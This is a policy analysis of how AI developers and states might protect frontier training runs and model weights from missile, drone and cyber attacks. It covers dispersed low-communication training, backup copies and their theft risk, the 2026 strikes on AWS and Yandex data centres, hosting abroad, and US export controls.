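*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The technical paper calls the speed comparison "somewhat contrived", because the conventional method ran without the extra bandwidth a company would reserve for it in a serious run. The more useful result is that learners spread across the four regions ran about as fast as learners in a single data center.

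In most of the simulated failures, chips broke at random and came back after repair, whereas a missile strike removes a whole site at once, perhaps for a year. Google also removed entire learners during its tests, and training continued. That is closer to an attack, but it doesn't show what happens if the attacker also hits the syncer or the links between sites. The syncer runs on ordinary processors and needs far less hardware than a learner, so keeping a spare elsewhere should be cheap. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all sites agree exactly after each round, which makes training more robust when communication fails.

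### A 10-gigawatt run over company fiber

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of training that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several distant sites, while in decentralized training, independent contributors pool their chips with no central coordinator. A state protecting a major project would almost certainly use distributed training, as large companies already do. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances between its sites. Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

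The most detailed public design is in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which describes a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of new fiber would connect the sites. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and the run would last about 100 days.

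The design doesn't use DiLoCo. It exchanges gradients at every step, as ordinary training does, and buys enough fiber to make that fast. The steps of the calculation are:

1. At this scale, a batch can usefully hold about 1.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With 2,000 trillion tokens of data, that gives about 1.8 million steps, or 4.8 seconds per step.
2. To slow training by no more than 5%, each exchange has to finish within about 250 milliseconds.
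3. Signals need 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, which leaves most of the time for sending data.
4. Sending 72 trillion numbers in that time takes links of 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable.

Epoch AI estimates that a network of such links would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the sites without chips. Splitting the training across sites would add at most five days. One fiber pair in this design carries about 51 Tbit/s, so in the trillion-parameter example, a company with its own cable could exchange updates at every step and still keep the pause under 5%.

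A project with good fiber links between its sites can disperse without low-communication training. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo help protect a project because training can continue over whatever links survive an attack. A developer could perhaps use both approaches, synchronizing its sites at every training step in normal times and switching to DiLoCo after an attack.

Epoch AI designed the network to secure electricity rather than to survive missiles, and expected companies to prefer single large campuses until they needed around 10 gigawatts. Spreading training across sites adds links that can fail, complicates checkpoints and scheduling, and requires permits and skilled workers at every location. A government worried about missiles might accept these drawbacks even where a company would not.

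### Volunteer runs over the ordinary internet

Decentralized projects can't lay their own fiber, so they rely on existing internet connections. A home connection uploads at around 60 Mbit/s, and at that speed ordinary data parallelism would need about 5,000 years to train a 671-billion-parameter model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). DiLoCo, a method in which sites synchronize less often, and heavy compression of the data they exchange make it possible to train smaller models.

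The best-documented large run produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. About 17 participants contributed to an average round, and at least 70 took part at some point. In a typical round, they trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The updates were compressed more than 146-fold and sent over connections of 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up.

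Covenant-72B is roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2, but did worse on some tests of common sense. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter (*ImportAI 449*, 2026) that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

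Others have since claimed larger runs. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls Orion-100B the largest decentralized run announced. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its run used only 48 older A100 chips in five American data centers. It reached about 65% of the speed of centralized training. Even at their theoretical top speed, 48 A100s would take about a year to do as much computing as Covenant-72B required. The company 0G cites its own 107-billion-parameter system, which it presents as a demonstration of a training framework rather than a finished model.

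Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about a thousand times as many. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, the largest in December 2026 would take closer to ten thousand times as many as Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used to train models over the internet had been growing about twentyfold a year, fast enough to catch up with frontier training in five or six years if both trends held. Covenant-72B and Orion-100B fell short of that pace, and Covenant-72B's total compute is within the range Epoch AI had already given for earlier runs. Epoch AI expected the bandwidth problem to be solvable but doubted that volunteers could gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

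These projects are useful to a state mainly as a test of the method. They show that a training run for a 72-billion-parameter model can continue while participants join and leave over poor connections. Google's tests showed this only for smaller models.

### Reinforcement learning and inference spread more easily

Developers use reinforcement learning after pre-training to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the work is generating attempts, which a site can do alone, even with a version of the model that is a few updates old. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter run by the company Prime Intellect, involved more than 800 machines and used four times as much computing to generate attempts as to train the model. At that ratio, about 80% of the computing could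 be spread across many sites.

The machines still need fresh weights from time to time. A new version of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per parameter, takes about 27 minutes to arrive over a 10 Gbit/s link and nearly four and a half hours over 1 Gbit/s. The quality of the trained model is also less certain. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause might be its reinforcement learning rather than the dispersal.

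Inference is the easiest part to disperse because the copies of a model don't need to exchange data with one another. Any site with enough chips to hold one copy can serve users or run AI researchers on its own.

Splitting a single copy of a model across distant machines makes it slow, because every new token has to pass through all of them. BigScience's *Petals*, a volunteer system that does this, produces up to 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. That is fast enough for a chat, but a reasoning task of 100,000 tokens would take more than four and a half hours. Each inference site therefore has to be big enough for at least one whole copy, which for a frontier model means a few racks of equipment.

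### A strike on seven of ten sites

Suppose a 90-day run uses ten equal sites, and on day 45 an attacker destroys seven. The remaining work is 45 days for ten sites, or 450 site-days. The three surviving sites need 150 days to do it, so the run takes 195 days in all. If all the chips had been in one place, a successful strike would have stopped the run.

| Sites destroyed on day 45 | Days of training left | Delay in days |
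|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 3 | 64 | 19 |
| 5 | 90 | 45 |
| 7 | 150 | 105 |
| 8 | 225 | 180 |
| 9 | 450 | 405 |

The delay grows slowly at first and then very fast as more sites are destroyed. Destroying five of the ten sites delays training by 45 days, and destroying four more adds another 360. An attacker who wants a six-month delay has to destroy eight. Earlier strikes also cause longer delays. The same seven-site strike would leave 267 days of training if it came on day 10, but only 33 if it came on day 80.

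Whether spreading training across sites deters an attack depends partly on the number of sites. A RAND researcher doubted that the United States or China could destroy the other's AI infrastructure without nuclear weapons, but was considering hundreds of targets, far more than ten. A 105-day delay might also be all the attacker needs if its own project is three months behind.

The example favors the defender in some ways, because it assumes that the attacker doesn't come back, that the surviving sites can still reach one another, and that three sites train as efficiently as ten. The last assumption is probably fairly safe, though the engineers may have to retune the run. When fewer participants than expected joined Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues stretched out the schedule that controls how fast the weights change. Little finished work would be lost, because each site holds a full copy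 of the model. With exchanges every 500 ten-second steps, each destroyed site would lose at most about 83 minutes of unshared work.

The survival of the finished model is a separate matter, which depends on where its owner keeps copies of the weights.

### What the sites still share

The strike example treats the ten sites as independent. Real sites have a lot in common, and an attacker would look for what they share.

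Sites on one electricity grid could all lose power together, even if no missile hits them. Spain's blackout of April 2025 showed that a failure can spread across a whole country in seconds. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's design are all on the same synchronized grid, and the gas plants beside them may draw on the same pipelines. Separate grids or on-site generators would help, but they would cost more.

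The fiber linking the sites is another weak point. If the sites are connected in a ring, they all stay connected after one cut, but two cuts can split the network. Nobody can guard 4,800 kilometers of buried cable. Low-communication training makes cuts less harmful, because a site can keep training alone for a while and may need only a few gigabits per second from a backup route. Repair crews can often fix a land cable within a day or two, so an attacker would have to cut cables repeatedly to keep the sites disconnected.

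Shared software may be the most serious weakness, since one piece of malware could reach every site and the system that coordinates them. Covenant-72B's participants were scattered, but they passed every update through a single company's storage service and relied on a validator to decide which updates to accept.

Averaging also lets a saboteur spread damage, because a corrupted update from one site changes the model at every other site. Lidin and colleagues accepted work from strangers, so they had to plan for this. Their validator tested whether sampled updates improved the model, and they rescaled unusually large updates so that no participant could dominate the average. A state that fears infiltrators would want similar checks on its own sites.

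Spreading a project across many sites makes it harder to bomb but probably easier to steal from, because more sites mean more guards, technicians and suppliers whom a foreign service might recruit. If each site independently had a 3% chance of containing a successful spy, the chance of at least one across ten sites would be 26%. In DiLoCo, every site also holds the complete weights, so a thief needs to get into only the least secure one.

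Training also becomes less efficient as sites multiply. Epoch AI estimates from earlier DiLoCo experiments that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. A model that takes 90 days to train on one site would then take about 135 on eight, even without an attack. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites gives a sixfold penalty. Google's newer results look better. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with eight decoupled learners scored 68.0% on text tests and 55.3% on vision tests, against 67.8% and 56.2% for ordinary training on the same amount of data. Decoupled DiLoCo reports a slight drop in quality on a smaller model with sixteen learners, but suggests that larger models and more data would reduce it.

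Training a frontier model across ten sites might take almost no extra time, or it might add several weeks to a three-month run. A project with enough private fiber can avoid most of any delay by having the sites exchange updates at every training step, but it then depends on that fiber.

### Does dispersal defeat regulation?

Many proposals for governing AI assume that frontier training needs large, conspicuous clusters of chips, which governments can find and monitor. That assumption weakens if developers can train the same models on chips spread across many sites.

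*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that regulators could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if distributed methods keep scaling. It also considers the broader objection that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that nobody can realistically control all of it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* likewise concludes that some developers could organize their hardware to escape registration and monitoring. It treats this as a reason to design better rules, and recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips and using forensic accounting.

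Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, told Transformer that fears about dispersed training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier model, however many buildings they put them in, so there are few owners to watch. Kryś and colleagues say that dispersed training is harder to detect and shut down. But it doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so they expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

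The two sides are partly talking about different models, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A frontier training run needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, so the argument from ownership seems strong there for now. It is weaker for models a few years behind, which far more groups can afford to train, and Epoch AI accepts that decentralized projects limit the reach of rules based on large data centers. Reinforcement learning could favor decentralized projects further, since it needs less communication between sites.

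A state-backed project has to worry about what a foreign rival can find, not about escaping its own regulators. Dispersal alone may not hide much, since even the smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would draw 300 megawatts.

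## Copies of the weights and recovery after an attack

A trained model is much easier to save than the data center that produced it, whose chips take months to replace. The weights are files, so their owner can send a copy to another city in minutes and store it for almost nothing. They don't change after training ends, and a single good copy is enough to recover the model.

### How much there is to copy

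Take again a model with 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each. Its weights fill 2 terabytes, and copying them over a 100 Gbit/s line takes

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds

or just under three minutes.

A full checkpoint also includes the optimizer's state. For AdamW, this is two running averages per weight, so the full checkpoint takes up 6 terabytes at 2 bytes per number. Developers often store each average in 4 bytes and keep an extra 4-byte copy of each weight for precision, which brings the total to 14 terabytes.

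| What the project copies | Size | Time at 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 2 TB | 2 min 40 s |
| Checkpoint, 2 bytes per number | 6 TB | 8 min |
| Checkpoint with more precise optimizer state | 14 TB | 19 min |
| Text for training (30 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each) | 120 TB | 2 h 40 min |

Real transfers are somewhat slower. Images and video would make the training data far larger, but the project can copy most of it before the run begins.

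A project has to keep sending out new checkpoints as training continues. If it sends the 14-terabyte version every hour, it uses about a third of the line's capacity and would lose at most 80 minutes of work in a strike. It should also keep old checkpoints, in case someone has tampered with the recent ones. Keeping one for each day of a 100-day run takes 1,400 terabytes, or about sixty large hard drives.

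### The odds that one copy survives

If an attacker has the same chance *d* of destroying each of *n* copies, and the copies are independent, then

P(at least one survives) = 1 − *d*ⁿ

Suppose *d*, the chance that the attacker destroys any given copy, is 90%. With five copies, the chance that at least one survives is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. Reaching 99% takes 44 copies. To have a 95% chance of destroying all twenty, the attacker would need a 99.7% chance of destroying each one. It would also have to find them all without knowing how many there are.

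Copies are seldom independent, though. One administrator's account may be able to delete several of them. Automatic backup software can overwrite good files with corrupted ones at every site, and an owner who encrypts all the copies with one key loses them all if the key is lost. Suppose that, in addition to the separate attacks, there is a 30% chance that one such event destroys every copy. The chance that at least one of twenty copies survives then falls from 88% to 61%, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 70%. A drive in a vault, with no network connection and its own custodian, therefore adds more protection than another copy on the same cloud account.

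### More copies, more chances of theft

Every copy is also something to steal. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists model weights among the assets that could draw foreign intelligence services, non-state groups and insiders to an AI data center. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of theft, the two risks compare as follows:

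| Copies | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that someone steals at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 44 | 99% | 59% |

Protecting a few copies well works better than adding more. If the owner hides or guards five copies well enough to cut the attacker's chance of destroying each one from 90% to 50%, the chance that at least one survives rises to 97%, while the chance of theft stays at or below 10%.

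Encrypting the backups makes theft harder, because a thief then needs the key as well as the file. The owner can split the key into five shares, any three of which rebuild it. A thief then has to steal three shares, and a saboteur who wants to make the copies unreadable has to destroy three. But a data center has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the working copies are probably at greater risk of theft than the backups. If a project already serves its model from thirty sites, keeping two encrypted drives in vaults adds little to the risk of theft.

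### How the denial window closes

An attacker has only a short time to stop a rival from obtaining a model, because the weights are soon copied, but it has much longer to stop the rival from using the model.

Before training starts, there is no model to save. An attacker can delay the whole project by destroying its building, chips or power supply, leaving the owner with only its data, code and staff. In October 2026, as part of an ordinary war, Ukraine struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

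A strike during training destroys little work if a recent checkpoint is stored elsewhere, but the project still can't finish the model until it finds more chips. Strikes may become less effective even before training ends, because a late checkpoint can be nearly as capable as the final model.

Over a fast connection, a copy of the finished model could be out of an attacker's reach three minutes after training ends. An attacker that waits for proof of a dangerous capability may be too late to destroy the model, and would then have to target its use instead. Hendrycks thinks that an intelligence recursion, his clearest trigger for maiming attacks, would probably take months, long enough for rivals to see and disrupt it. MIRI objects that this trigger comes at the last point when anyone could react, and that others expect the process to move too fast for a response.

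Release or theft also puts the model beyond its owner's control. If a developer publishes the weights, strangers can download them within hours, and no attack can remove all those copies. After a theft, anyone else who wants to stop the model has to deal with both the developer and the thief. A rival that plans to bomb a project would benefit from stealing the weights first, since it could then run the model while the victim had the weights but no hardware to run them on.

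### What a strike can still deny

Attacking the chips can keep an owner from improving its model or running it on a large scale. How much this matters depends on the capability. A single copy, which needs only a few racks of equipment, might be enough to write a cyberweapon or plan an attack with a pathogen. Automated research needs thousands of copies. If an attack left an owner with a tenth of its chips, it could run 1,000 copies instead of 10,000, and a month-long research program would take ten months, assuming the work divides perfectly among copies.

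Training a successor is harder still, because a 100-day run would take 1,000 days on a tenth of the chips. If the largest runs elsewhere kept growing fivefold a year, in two years the surviving model would be competing with models trained with 25 times as much computation. So a saved model loses much of its strategic value if its owner can't replace the chips, though it remains as dangerous as it was on the day of the strike.

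### Does sabotage only delay a project?

MIRI gives several reasons for thinking that sabotage would mostly delay a project. Developers can go back to the last good checkpoint, and malware that destroys hardware would probably reach only part of it. MIRI says even Stuxnet likely affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges within its reach. AI chips differ in design and belong to several organizations, and operators who notice an attack can switch off the power. Hitting enough targets with bombs and missiles is also difficult.

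MIRI also draws on tabletop exercises in which players take the roles of the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. The essay reports that espionage, cyberattacks and even strikes had not halted AI development in any exercise observed, but it calls this a limited sample. The results also depend heavily on what the organizers assume about the attacks.

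Even a delay may be enough for an attacker whose own project is close behind. A state with no competing project could use the time to negotiate or prepare defenses.

Repeated delays can also add up to denial. Suppose a run needs 100 days of work, and every 30 days a saboteur forces the developers back to an older checkpoint:

- If each attack costs 10 days of work, the run takes 140 days.
- If each costs 25 days, it takes 450.
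- If each costs 30 days, it never finishes.

A saboteur needs new ways in to keep up its attacks, because the developers will close each one they discover. It also needs to slow its own side less than its rival. In MIRI's exercises, both countries practiced sabotage, so neither necessarily gained on the other.

MIRI's argument is strongest when the project has a long lead and can withstand a delay of months. In a close race, the same delay could decide the outcome. MIRI also accepts that cautious leaders might give up a project if they thought they would very likely lose a massive investment, even if leaders more willing to take risks would go ahead.

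### Iran's strikes on Amazon in March 2026

The attacks on cloud companies in 2026 tested both backups and repairs. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone exploded near one in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage.

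TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans failed because they relied on other zones to take over, and the attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

AWS's expectations for recovery worsened over time. On March 3, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company expected a "prolonged" recovery. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* reported that on April 30 AWS said the UAE region would need several more months, and advised customers to move whatever they could still reach and restore the rest from remote backups. On September 15, AWS announced that some of the data was permanently lost. Markovic (2026), in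 *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that the loss covers everything that customers kept only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. Repairs to the other two UAE zones were continuing, and AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Most customers had already moved by then. AWS said that they had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. Some services came back fast:

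- Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, was online again by Tuesday, March 3, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*. Several banks and payment companies also had outages.
- Policybazaar UAE, which sells insurance online, was 60 to 70% operational by that Friday, as Business Recorder reported. It was working with AWS to move its data out of the region temporarily, for which it needed regulatory approval.

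A company with a recent copy outside the Gulf could be running again long before AWS repaired the buildings. AWS makes customers responsible for their own remote backups, so those who relied only on its Gulf zones had no copy elsewhere. An AI developer could make the same mistake by keeping all its checkpoints within range of the same drones, even if they were in different buildings.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex in October 2026

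Ukraine did more damage to Yandex, Russia's main internet company, because it hit half of the company's large data centers in four days. Drones struck Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely and that Kaluga lost several modules. Yandex's email, taxi, payment and map services failed across Russia, and The Insider found disruption in at least six countries.

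Yandex had prepared for the loss of a data center with regular drills in which it shut down one of its six sites and shifted the work to the others, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. The third strike used up the spare capacity. If the six sites were equal, Yandex could run each at up to 83% of capacity and still cover the loss of one. With three gone, the remaining sites could carry only 60% of that load. To cover the loss of three, Yandex would have had to keep every site half empty in normal times, which is very expensive. It instead sent customers to its competitors VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud.

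A month later, Yandex had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. It could not recover the other 2.84% because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex has since made backups the default and opened secret availability zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

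Replacing the hardware is slower. A source in the Russian IT industry told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries could take up to six months, and others in the market thought it nearly impossible to buy many servers before the end of the year.

The two sites that shut down also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin, which it uses to train language models. The supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, which are hard for Russia to replace because of sanctions. Early reports suggested that the chips were lost. In Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), four specialists were convinced that the company's computing capacity had been seriously damaged. The data centers cool their servers with filtered outside air, so smoke could have carried soot onto the circuit boards and caused short circuits.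 Cleaning the equipment could take months, and replacing the chips could take years.

On October 26, Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer sites (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). Yandex has an interest in playing down the damage, but the specialists were reasoning from the cooling design and had not inspected the machines. If the company is right, Ukraine stopped the supercomputers without destroying them. They were still offline when Yandex announced this, more than two weeks after the first strike.

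### From cloud customers to frontier developers

The outages are fairly good evidence about buildings and equipment, since AI data centers also depend on power, cooling and parts that are slow to arrive. They are weaker evidence about models, because a frontier developer has only a few terabytes of weights and a strong reason to copy them, while Yandex and AWS stored data for many thousands of customers, some of whom had never arranged a backup. The data that Yandex's customers lost, by Meduza's estimate, would take up as much space as the weights of 50,000 models with a trillion parameters each.

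Neither attacker is known to have searched for backups. Iranian state media said Iran chose the Bahrain site because the site supported American military and intelligence operations, so destroying data may not have been the aim. A state trying to eliminate a particular model would probably combine missiles with cyberattacks on the developer's storage and look for the vaults. Yandex customers with backups did well, but this is weak evidence of how copies would fare against such an attacker.

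A frontier project would find it harder to replace lost computing power than Careem and Policybazaar did after the outages. Those companies needed ordinary servers, which other AWS regions could supply. A frontier project would need AI chips, and few owners leave enough of them idle for a large training run. A project that had already spread its training across several sites could continue on the surviving ones, and one with spare chips could rebuild sooner, but others might wait a year or more.

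Yandex's move is also difficult to repeat at that scale. Its three supercomputers draw only a few megawatts and contain a few thousand chips in a few hundred servers, which trucks can carry. A project that had to leave New Carlisle would need to find somewhere with about a thousand megawatts of power and enough cooling.

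## Moving projects to allied or third countries

Yandex moved its supercomputers to other sites inside Russia. A state can also place a project, or a copy of it, in another country, so that an attacker has to strike at a greater distance or come into conflict with another state. Most AI computing abroad is there for other reasons, such as cheap power, investors' money, or access to chips and customers.

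Ukraine is the clearest case of a state moving its computing to escape attack. According to *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group led at Aalto University, the Ukrainian government moved core systems to American cloud providers in the first months of the 2022 invasion, and the country's largest bank reportedly did the same. DIESL considers Ukraine's most critical state data fairly safe from Russian strikes as a result. But Ukraine moved databases and government services, which need far less power than training a frontier model.

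### What foreign territory can offer

Moving a project abroad can protect it by putting it farther from an attacker. Ekibastuz, a Kazakh town with a large planned data center, is about 2,700 kilometers east of Kharkiv, and a Ukrainian drone would have to cross Russia to reach it. But a site far from one enemy may be close to another. The largest American AI site, in Indiana, is roughly 10,000 kilometers from Iran, while the AI campus in Abu Dhabi is about 250 kilometers from the Iranian coast.

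A project may also be safer in a country that the attacker doesn't want to fight. Ukraine, for example, would lose a lot by bombing neutral Kazakhstan. But a neutral host has little loyalty to the project and controls its power supply. Many bitcoin miners moved to Kazakhstan after China banned mining in 2021. In January 2022 the Kazakh government shut down the internet during unrest, and later that month the grid operator cut the miners' electricity because of a power shortage.

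An attacker has more to fear if the host country has an ally that has promised to defend it. NATO members have agreed to treat an armed attack on any of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, though each decides for itself how to respond. The treaty would cover an American data center in Norway but not one in the Gulf. However, a data center may draw its host into a war the country could otherwise have avoided, so the host may refuse the project or close it when a crisis begins.

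A company under sanctions or export controls may be able to buy or rent equipment abroad that it can't get at home. This works only while the country that imposed the restrictions tolerates it. That country can press the host to expel the project, or threaten to cut off the project's chip suppliers.

### American computing in the Gulf

The United States and the UAE announced their joint AI campus during President Trump's visit in May 2025. According to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In return, it gained access to Nvidia's AI chips and other advanced American technology. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, which leads the project. The first 200 megawatts of the campus were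 due to start operating in 2026.

These terms are about money, technology and China. American companies also have practical reasons to build abroad. Brookings lists slow grid connections, environmental reviews, a shortage of construction workers, and local opposition that has led some US counties to temporarily ban new data centers. Gulf states offer plentiful energy and capital, and easier permits. Brookings also says that the United States currently has some of the world's shortest waits for power, so the need to build abroad may be less clear than these obstacles suggest.

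Gulf states had also long marketed themselves as safe havens, Daniel Benaim, a former US official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters. That became much harder in 2026, when Iran answered American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at neighbors that host American forces. The first phase of the campus, a cluster called Stargate UAE, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and came under attack during the war. In April, Iran's armed forces warned in a video that Stargate UAE was a potential target.

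Brookings is studying which AI workloads and assets could go in which countries, and under what conditions, in a series of papers that began in August 2026. It has not yet proposed an answer. It notes that answering queries close to users reduces delays, while training can happen almost anywhere. It is more worried about sites where companies develop frontier models, including sites that run models for research, because losing one could quickly lead to a strategic disadvantage.

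This suggests the Gulf is a better place for serving local customers than for training new models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If Iran destroyed a data center that only served local customers, Emirati users would lose service or have to rely on slower connections to other countries, but American developers could continue training at home. If the site was also being used to train a frontier model, the developer might have to find a gigawatt of computing elsewhere.

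An agreement to use the campus only for inference would be hard to enforce, because the same chips can train models. It would also leave the working copies of the weights at risk of theft.

Brookings also worries about dependence. If much of American AI moved abroad, host governments would gain leverage in disputes with Washington, and moving the data centers back would be slow and expensive. Brookings draws an imperfect comparison with Taiwan, where much advanced chipmaking is concentrated. The United States might end up making new defense commitments to protect its data centers, because an agreement with the host about who may inspect the servers wouldn't protect them from a third country's missiles.

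### Russia looks for capacity in Central Asia

Russia kept most of its computing at home before the October strikes. DIESL explains that Russian law requires companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country, and that sanctions have made foreign-hosted services hard to use. Russia has about 4.2 gigawatts of data center capacity, but much of it mines cryptocurrency and can't run banking or government services.

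On November 2, President Putin signed a decree meant to keep Russian online services running. Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026) reports that owners of private data centers must reserve a tenth of their capacity for the state. A government commission may also allow the use of data centers abroad, if the Federal Security Service (FSB) agrees. Kommersant's *Частные дата-центры обяжут выделить 10% мощностей под госнужды* (2026) reports that owners can keep renting out the reserved capacity but must hand it over within a day if the commission asks, at a price capped by the commission.

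By early November, companies had begun asking for permission to use foreign sites. Kommersant, citing the newspaper Vedomosti, reported on November 16 that at least three Russian data center operators were negotiating with providers in Central Asia over backup storage and GPU rental. The government had not yet appointed the commission's members.

Kazakhstan has little room for them. Kommersant's *Облака на прокат* (2026) reports that Kazakhtelecom has about 25 megawatts of data center capacity, 95% of it in use, and about 47% of the country's commercial market. The whole market would then be about

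25 MW ÷ 0.47 ≈ 53 MW

which is less than half of the 115 megawatts that Yandex is estimated to have lost. Kazakhtelecom's free capacity is only about 1.25 megawatts, enough for fewer than a thousand modern AI chips. Ekibastuz is due to get a cluster of almost 250 megawatts by 2028, but its builders plan to use American chips and have an American tenant in mind. Experts doubt that it would accept Russian customers.

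Most Russian companies are keeping their main systems in place and want either a backup copy abroad or, for the most critical services, a second system that runs all the time. Alexei Borshchov, who designs AI projects at the Russian software business Avandoc, told Kommersant that companies may legally keep only encrypted backups of their data abroad. Working with personal data there is more difficult. The weights of a large model would fit easily among such backups, so Kazakhstan could help Russia preserve a model. However, it has far too little spare capacity to replace a large training site.

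Some companies are looking for backup sites in Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan at the same time. Belarus is a close Russian ally, but it borders Ukraine, and Minsk is much nearer to Ukrainian territory than the Russian city of Vladimir, where drones shut down a Yandex data center. Kazakhstan is a better choice than Belarus for protection from drones.

The strikes sped up a move that had already begun. Even before the attacks, Borshchov says, requests for some data centers were about 50% higher from July to October than in the first half of the year. The cloud company ITGlobal announced an expansion in Kazakhstan in August, according to CNews' *Itglobal.сom расширил облачную инфраструктуру в Казахстане на фоне растущего спроса* (2026). A week after the first strike on Yandex, ITGlobal said it would double its capacity in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Uzbekistan, CNews' *Itglobal.com удвоит облачные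 мощности в Казахстане, Белоруссии и Узбекистане* (2026) reported. ITGlobal sells this capacity, so it has a reason to advertise the demand. Companies were also struggling to find space at home, where cloud capacity was almost 90% full by November.

### Chinese companies and Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies have mostly used foreign data centers to get computing power that American export controls deny them at home. They can try to get it by having a foreign subsidiary buy chips or by renting time on chips that someone else owns. Protection from missiles does not seem to be the main benefit of either approach.

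The United States first addressed purchases by subsidiaries. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, issued guidance on sales to companies headquartered in China. Quartz (2026) reports that sellers need a license for advanced chips even if the buyer is a subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia. BIS said that the requirement dated from 2023. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that "bona fide" operators of existing data centers could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, though BIS did not define the term.

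A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Whether the rule applies depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese lab can't avoid it by renting computing through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

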